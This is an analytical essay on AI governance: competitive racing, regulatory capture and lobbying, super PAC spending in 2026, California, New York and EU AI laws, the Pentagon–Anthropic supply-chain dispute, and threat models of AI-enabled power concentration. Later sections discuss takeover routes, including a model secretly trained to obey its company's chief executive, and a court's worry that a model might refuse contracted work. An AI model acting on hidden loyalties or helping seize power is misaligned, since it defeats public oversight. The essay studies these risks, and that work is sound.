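If companies restrain themselves mainly because they fear regulation, they should become more careful when a law looks likely and relax when it no longer does. Anthropic weakened its pledge when Washington was hostile to AI regulation, which is consistent with this prediction but equally consistent with the company's own explanation about competitors. The Congress elected in November 2026 would provide a better test if it threatened to legislate and then failed to. A company that feared only regulation would loosen its safeguards soon afterwards.

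Private documents could settle more than these comparisons can. Musk's lawsuit produced hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes, as well as the diaries of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Similar records from the week OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might show whether its leaders talked mostly about victims, lawyers or senators.

### What the race does to each reason

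Competition can give even a conscientious leader a reason not to pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that only the leading company's AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the probability is 2% if the company is careful and 6% if it is careless. A careful leader that pauses and lets a careless rival take the lead then triples the probability of a catastrophe.

Every company can think of itself as the careful one. Suppose two rivals are equally careful, and the risk is 4% whichever of them leads but would fall to 1% if both slowed down. Each refuses to pause because it distrusts the other, so the public faces four times the risk it needs to. Sharma and Monalisa find this logic in Coxon's account, in which each company can consider itself responsible even though the race as a whole is irresponsible.

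Fear of lawsuits also restrains companies less as the reward for winning grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. In the extreme case, it doesn't restrain them at all. thezvi remarks that if Anthropic's AI killed everyone, its shares and bonds would perform identically. Customers' trust is an unreliable restraint because customers also leave companies that fall behind. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to disappointing models and a strong competitor.

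Commitments to suppliers add to the pressure. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the $69.8 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than one year's. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November, so it could survive a pause of several months. It could hardly survive a long one, because it has to pay for much of the computing power even if it goes unused.

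The race also gives companies less reason to fear regulation, because they can tell a government that strict rules would put a foreign rival ahead. Strine notes that corporations have long played countries off against each other over taxes and labour rights. He compares competition without enforced rules to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half.

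An agreement that bound all the leading companies would remove much of this pressure, since none of them would fall behind the others by slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise to admit evaluators because doing so barely slows either company. Training less would slow them far more, and neither has offered to do it first.

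## Whether laws and regulators can restrain AI companies

A law can bind every developer at once, which no company's promise can do. But companies help write the laws that apply to them, and regulators have to enforce those laws against firms that know far more about AI than the regulators do.

### How companies influence the rules

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues give an early account of how companies influence policy. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks, and asked which kinds of influence mattered most.

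| Kind of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Funding research, sharing computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
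| Influence over the media | Shaping what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favours for politicians | 4 |

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades a senator to drop an unworkable clause has not engaged in capture. The test is hard to apply because the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and a rule can serve one goal at the expense of another.

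Most of the experts thought that industry hadn't yet captured US policy. The experts worried more about weak rules or none than about rules that keep competitors out, which Stigler expected established firms to seek. Only three discussed competition. Citing other writers rather than their interviews, Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen on it in private.

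The study records what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI models. None of the interviewees was working for a company that develops these models. The study is therefore more useful for identifying where influence might occur than for judging how much there is.

Transcripts of public hearings show signs of agenda-setting. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeated three ideas, which senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. For example, Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's systems might one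 day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

Leach's evidence is weaker on who influenced whom. She pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar one from Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. The academic Stuart Russell put the highest value on AI's benefits of any witness, yet he had also signed a letter calling for a pause in development, so believing in the benefits evidently doesn't commit someone to light regulation.

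In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use even their safety work to influence lawmakers. In 2023 OpenAI called methods for testing AI "nascent" and urged the government to concentrate on developing them. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited the immaturity of these methods as a reason for California not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think such arguments steer governments towards voluntary standards and let the industry decide when the science is ready.

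They don't claim that the tests are useless, and the companies may well have been right about the science. But a company that was serious about the argument could say what results would make the tests good enough to write into law. Without such a standard, the argument would justify waiting indefinitely.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and found that businesses cited fewer sources, relative to comment length, than other organizations did. This is roughly the opposite of another worry, that companies might bury regulators in technical evidence that nobody else can check. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times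 as many research articles as businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that companies aren't capturing regulators through public comments alone. They couldn't measure whether officials acted on the evidence, partly because many of the consultations haven't led to rules. A company that can meet an official in private may also have less need to cite evidence in its public comments. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that, by one count, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

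In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 ways companies can bend regulation and identify 249 instances in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but say their study doesn't measure how much of it occurs. A count of news reports can't show that, because journalists choose stories that are newsworthy.

### What election money bought

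Donations probably wouldn't rank near the bottom of the list today. In federal filings for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million. People connected with AI spent far more on the November 2026 elections, largely through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

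Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives figures for both, based partly on the groups' own counts.

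| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. Competitive races are a better test. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combined AI and cryptocurrency super PACs and found that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

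The most surprising defeat was in South Carolina, which President Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. AI-linked groups put $4.8 million into the campaign of the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many of these Republicans might therefore have lost even if someone else had paid for their advertising.

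Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. He is the best-known apparent victim of industry money, but Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Leading the Future's campaign may still have frightened other legislators who were thinking of sponsoring such a law.

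The spending also provoked opposition. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. This is a rare case of staff restraining an executive's political spending. Leading the Future had concentrated on primaries, where it thought money had more effect, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both networks then mostly stayed out of the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good.

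Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

None of this shows that money has changed a vote on an AI law. If it does, it will probably be to block a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. A group that opposes a law therefore needs the support of fewer senators than a group that wants one, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election.

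### Three laws from proposal to final text

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's Senate Bill 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that much of the industry fought it as hard as it could, although it covered only a very narrow class of models.

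Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly required companies to publish their safety plans. A July version would also have required independent audits starting in 2030. In September, legislators removed the audits and limited the more extensive requirements to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Newsom signed it. Technology companies had fought compulsory audits elsewhere, so they are the most likely source of the decision to remove them, though this is unproven.

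In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul did most of the rewriting of the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies pressed Hochul to veto or weaken the bill, and she proposed replacing most of it with the text of California's law. In December she and the sponsors agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

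The European Union's AI Act became stricter on general-purpose models during drafting. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for them, and the European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these rules with codes of conduct. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. The final Act of 2024 kept binding duties and set extra ones for models trained using more than 10^25 computing operations. It exempted open-source models from some of the duties.

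The 2026 delay affected the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, saying that the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied, and postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It left the duties on frontier models in place.

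The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to postpone part of it. The difference shows that a slow legislature can move quickly when companies and governments both want a delay. It doesn't prove regulatory capture, because changing a date is much easier than writing a law, and the standards really were late.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* criticizes plans to give AI developers more freedom to process sensitive personal data. Under these plans, a deepfake generator might be allowed to use such data without people's consent, while a conventional program used in medical research would still need consent. This distinction doesn't seem to serve any public interest.

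### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal duties in their place. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, written before the Senate voted on the measure, warned against letting AI firms set the terms and called for testing before release and stronger antitrust enforcement. The Senate removed the measure from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

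Supporters failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill that December. In an executive order, President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, although Birhane and colleagues describe this one as a ban on state AI regulation.

Congress hasn't passed an AI safety law. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* describes federal AI safety regulation as on indefinite hold.

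Inertia in Congress has blocked both federal safety rules and a federal override of state laws. For now this favours the states, because their laws apply as long as Congress does nothing. If Congress overrode those laws without creating federal duties, the same inertia would protect the companies, since 41 senators could block new federal rules. A slow legislature's effect on AI companies depends mostly on which rules are already in force when it stalls.

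### Enforcement so far

| Law | Who enforces it | From | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Commission | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

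California's largest fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the fuller duties. A developer with $20 billion of revenue could face an EU fine of about $600 million, 600 times California's maximum. A company might skip a test and accept California's fine if that gained it a week on a rival, though it would still have to worry about the publicity.

California's SB 53 requires AI companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company is less likely to break the law if its framework is vague. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

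The Commission has stronger powers on paper. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the market, and fine a company merely for giving a false answer. LawAI explains that the Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on what counts as serious. OpenAI apparently did not report the flooding of the software registry, and the Commission's decision on whether to pursue it would show how broadly the Commission interprets that duty, although the incident happened before its power to fine took effect.

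In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers without a new AI law. But since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its commissioners for any reason. The agency has already reversed itself once to suit his policy. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews, and cited the administration's AI plan. Companies under investigation therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

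Regulators have changed companies' behaviour most quickly by using older laws. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In January 2026 users of xAI's Grok were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, and within days xAI restricted the image feature.

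Enforcement was easier in both cases because the harm was visible, the victims were identifiable, and the company could fix the problem by changing a product. The law that delayed the EU's high-risk rules also bans AI systems that make such images, starting in December 2026. An overworked regulator would find it much harder to stop a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor, because the regulator might not know that this had happened.

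### Telling capture from a wish for clear rules

When an AI company supports a law, it may have captured the lawmaking process, or it may want to know what the rules are. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested both explanations. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public, while another thought large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would require little change from them and force competitors to adopt the same practices.

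*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because interest groups could capture it, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It gives equal weight to the risk of capture by groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the health care industry. For example, lawyers could persuade a regulator to ban AI from giving legal advice, which would hurt AI companies, among others.

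Several facts that outsiders could check would help to separate the two explanations.

| What to check | Suggests capture | Suggests a wish for clear rules |
|---|---|---|
| What companies had to change when the law took effect | Almost nothing | Costly new duties that they had accepted |
| Their private letters to legislators | They ask for less than they say in public | They ask for the same |
| Their terms for overriding state laws | No federal duties in exchange | Federal duties at least as strict |
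| Their view of audits and larger fines | They support the law until it includes these | They accept them if the wording is precise |

On audits and fines, the American record looks more like capture by weakening than like Stigler's version. California's SB 53 lost its audits, and New York's law lost its release ban and nine-tenths of its maximum fines. A company that wanted only clarity had no reason to object to the size of a fine. Both laws also exempt smaller companies from their main duties, an exemption that an industry trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to want. The largest developers already published safety plans before SB 53, so that duty changed little for them, but reporting incidents to the state was new. The ten-year moratorium included no federal duties in exchange, so a company that lobbied for it can't easily claim that it only wanted one clear set of rules.

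Anthropic is the hardest case to classify because it has paid for campaigns to regulate its own industry. It may believe in the rules, but it may also expect them to cost its rivals more, since it already does much of what they require. Its response to a rule that hurt it at least as much as its competitors would distinguish between these motives. One such rule would be a limit on using AI to develop more powerful AI, since Anthropic has told investors that this kind of development is its core plan.

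The new Congress could provide similar evidence about campaign money. If a bill requiring audits came to a vote, researchers could compare the votes of members Leading the Future had supported with those of unsupported members from the same party and similar districts. They would also need to know what each member had said about AI before the spending began, because super PACs tend to support candidates who already agree with them.

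## Whether governments and AI companies check each other or combine

The US government both regulates AI companies and buys from them. In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic went to court over what the company could forbid the department to do with its AI. Madison would have expected two ambitious institutions to restrain each other, but they might gain more by working together.

### Two limits in a contract

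The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. That September, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all but two restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding each time.

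The surveillance limit could matter a lot for the president's list. Agencies lawfully hold or can buy many records about people's travel and money, so an agency's lawyers might well call the search lawful. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would then have no contractual reason to object, but Anthropic might have had one under its terms.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept the phrase, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. He also proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products,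 and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

Hegseth's order required every military contractor to cut its commercial ties with Anthropic. This threatened the company far more than losing its own Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate, not a court award.

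In March the department issued formal designations under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts.

| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 2026 |
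| Practical effect | Contractors may use Claude in their other business | The department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, four weeks after the blacklisting. She thought Anthropic would probably win and was already suffering irreparable harm. On 27 August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she ruled for the company on four of its five claims and made her block on the first designation permanent.

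Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but she objected to the attempt to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. The department had raised its assessment of the risk in its own memorandum because the company was talking to the press. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found the government's behaviour inconsistent. Hegseth had wanted to compel Anthropic to supply its technology days before he called the company a danger, and officials were still discussing how they might use its Mythos model.

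The appeals court in Washington considered the broader law on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed.

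By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still found that Anthropic had enough control, because it trained the model and could in theory send updates. The department had also failed to give Anthropic the advance notice that the law requires, but the majority treated this as a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

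On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What each side's supporters see in it

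The department's supporters see a private company trying to control the armed forces. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomes the ruling, arguing that the military shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made a similar complaint on CNBC the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he says the company forbids weapons development and battlefield management, a much longer list than the two limits in the court record.

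The argument is serious even if Michael overstated Anthropic's limits. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove Amodei. A company that could switch off a weapon during a war because it disapproved of the war would hold a public power that nobody had given it. Anthropic's limits were much narrower than that, and the department knew about them before it bought anything.

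Anthropic's supporters worry about what happens to the next supplier that refuses. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, since almost any product comes with some restrictions. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials also asked for a rehearing. Catholic theologians joined them, saying the company's position conforms with their church's teaching.

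Neither institution restrained the other alone. Anthropic could refuse, but only a court could stop the government from punishing the refusal, and the court did so only partially. Lin's injunction also came soon enough to matter to Anthropic, whose customers were deciding whether to leave.

The courts protected a supplier's freedom to refuse, which is different from protecting the public from surveillance. Within about a day of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks, though it said its terms included similar limits. The department also kept using Claude for operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted by Freedom Bunker. If one supplier refuses and an equally capable one accepts, the refusal does little more than make the government switch suppliers.

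Congress was the obvious body to decide what the military may do with AI, but it had left the matter to a contract negotiation. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default from the executive functions most easily abused, such as prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The president would have to submit a detailed plan for each system, including its safeguards, permitted users and test results. Congress would then authorize that system alone by ordinary law. Vendors and federal employees who knowingly helped with a forbidden system would face penalties.

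In one of O'Keefe's examples, which is close to the president's list, an AI system combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, finds thousands of unnoticed offences and recommends prosecutions. A government could use it against its opponents and leave its allies alone.

Under the proposal, deadlock in Congress would restrain the executive, because the ban would stay in place. O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might also block useful systems. He therefore proposes approving testing and narrow AI tools in advance, and giving Congress its own technical office with separate staff for each party. But Congress would first have to pass the ban, almost certainly over the objections of a president who would lose power by signing it.

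### A president and a company together

Madison's remedy fails if ambitious people in government and AI companies decide to share power. An alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company is, according to nonplus, one of the two most likely ways for a few people to take control. The other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Assuming obedient superintelligence, nonplus estimates a 23% chance of extreme power concentration. Most of that probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%.

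These percentages are one person's judgements, published on 26 November 2026 with wide ranges. They come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions, so the model can make the guesses consistent but not accurate. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages because readers can examine the reasoning behind it.

An AI-enabled coup looks more feasible when a company and a president work together, partly because each is best placed to stop the other. A company's own government is the main obstacle to a takeover by that company, but an allied president can drop an investigation, classify the work or grant the company emergency powers. The company can supply the president with AI systems that do what analysts and soldiers might refuse to do.

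Having several AI companies doesn't necessarily prevent such an alliance, because a president needs only one. Suppose each of three companies would agree with probability 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 0.66. But any company that refused would know what the president had asked for, and would have the motive and technical knowledge to expose it.

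An alliance between governments and AI companies might never look like a coup. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future in which voters still choose between candidates, and happily elect whoever offers them the most, because AI is making everybody richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. There would be no illegal order for a court to block.

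Allies can also fall out. In June 2025, days after Elon Musk had left his government post, he and Trump quarrelled in public. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk threatened to retire the SpaceX spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. According to press reports, officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts afterwards concluded that the government couldn't do without most of them.

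### A state that depends on one company

SpaceX was already hard to replace, and Cotra thinks an AI company could quite suddenly become much harder to replace. She argues that the gaps between today's leading developers are narrow, but that if AI begins to do most AI research, the same lead in time would become a much larger lead in ability. If research went ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

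The police and the army would need AI to defend the country against AI, and the leading AI company's system might be the only one good enough to defend against that same system. If the company had trained the system to obey its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would be like one run by foreign double agents. The company might instead keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military.

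This casts doubt on nonplus's reason for rating company-led routes at only 8%. A government can stop a company only if it notices in time and can still act without the company's help. Officials may well not notice in time, given how little they now learn about internal models. If research were moving ten times faster, a summary sent to California every three months would leave out most of what mattered.

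The Anthropic dispute gives a rough measure of the second condition. The department's technology office allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and by November Michael had said that the department wasn't using it for "war activities". So in 2026, when several other models were about as good, the US military could give up a leading model in well under a year. Giving up a model two and a half years ahead of the alternatives would be much harder, especially during a war.

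Cotra proposes two remedies. A company would have to offer for sale any model it used internally, which would stop it from keeping a private advantage. It would also have to train its models to obey the law over the company, with internal controls against anyone secretly training them otherwise. An outside body would need to verify both. But the first remedy would also let criminals buy models that a developer might have good reasons to hold back.

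Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks the government will probably nationalise the companies in whole or in part before the essay's scenario could happen. He expects the executive branch to then decide what goals to give the most advanced models and when to release them, which he also considers fairly dangerous.

### The East India Company

A private company has overpowered states before. The British East India Company, founded in 1600, minted coins, ran courts and collected taxes across much of India. Gautam Mukunda recounts in a Bloomberg column that its army grew to about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as Britain's own, who swore loyalty to the company rather than the Crown. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of British MPs owned its shares or took its money.

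Parliament did restrain the East India Company, but the process took 85 years. A financial crisis in 1772 forced the company to ask for a government loan, and Parliament attached conditions to it the following year. In 1784 Parliament set up a board of ministers to supervise the company's political decisions. It could also demand more whenever the company's charter expired, which happened every twenty years. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and most of its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over the company's territory and army in 1858, after the Indian uprising of the previous year.

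Parliament had chances to restrain the company when the company needed something from it, such as a loan or a new charter. AI companies need data centres, electricity and export licences, and governments can attach conditions to these. A company that had raised enough money and built its own power stations would be in a stronger position. The charters also suggest that permissions that expire could be useful, because the company then loses power if the legislature does nothing. O'Keefe suggests similar expiry dates for risky government systems.

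For much of this time the two institutions were partners. From 1767 the company paid the British government £400,000 a year to keep its territory. In 1769 famine struck Bengal, where the company had held the right to collect taxes since 1765. The company raised taxes despite the famine, and at least a million people died. The people of Bengal had no vote in Parliament and no shares in the company. Two institutions that check each other mainly protect themselves, and they may do nothing for people neither has to answer to.

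When the company ended, its subjects passed to another ruler and were not freed. Linch's prediction raises the same issue, since nationalising an AI company would transfer power from its chief executive to a president.

The uprising that finished the East India Company began among its own Indian soldiers, who turned their weapons on their officers. A company with an automated army wouldn't have to worry about that. But its government's police could probably reach its headquarters, whereas orders from London took months to reach Calcutta. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* calls SpaceX a more powerful East India Company that outsiders find even harder to control. The claim about control seems exaggerated, since SpaceX needs a federal licence for each of its launches.

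### The accord and the office that oversees it

By September 2026 the government and the AI companies were cooperating more closely, even while Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court. Four days after a court in Washington ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House accord alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce its requests that each company have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise the work.

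Görgen argues that the accord turned self-regulation from a bet the companies had made into state policy. The companies could point to a presidential endorsement when legislators proposed stricter rules, and the president could claim to have dealt with the summer's break-ins without passing a law. The accord also promised the public audits, but the auditors will report to the boards of the companies that hire them.

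Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has since adopted a charter and is working on rules for reporting breaches, hacks and rogue models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

A government office that receives such reports could fill part of the gap the accord leaves. But Clayton also oversees the US intelligence agencies, which are among the most likely users of powerful AI, and the president can dismiss him. His office may be quite good at restraining a careless company, but it is badly placed to restrain a president who wants to use what the company has built. An agency that Clayton oversees would probably be the one to compile a list of journalists.

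### One project or several

Some people would go further and merge the leading developers into one government-controlled project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running such a project, partly because start-ups couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies.

The safety case for one project rests mainly on time and security. A single project has no domestic rival to beat, so it can stop for several months to fix a fault. It also has fewer places to guard. To use invented figures again, if thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from any one developer, they have about a 14% chance of stealing them from at least one of three. Cotra says that keeping several companies level would help to prevent a takeover by any one of them, but she acknowledges that a tighter race leaves each less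 time to make sure its AI is under control.

Concerns about concentrated power mostly favour having several AGI projects rather than one. Hadshar and Davidson concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the Western projects would probably make things worse, chiefly because it would concentrate power. Anyone who captured the single project would control the whole Western effort, and an engineer who objected to its work would have no competitor to join. Sam Altman, who has an interest in the question because he runs one of the existing projects, also says in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* that the world is better off with several competing efforts.

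More projects also mean more people who might try to seize power. Suppose each project's head has a 10% chance of trying, and that with only one project nobody could stop the attempt, so the risk is 10%. With three projects, the chance that at least one head tries rises to about 27%, so having three is safer only if the others stop more than about 63% of attempts. Rivals a few months behind might manage that today. If Cotra is right about what happens when AI speeds up research, they would have little chance against a leader that had pulled far ahead, and three projects would then be riskier than one.

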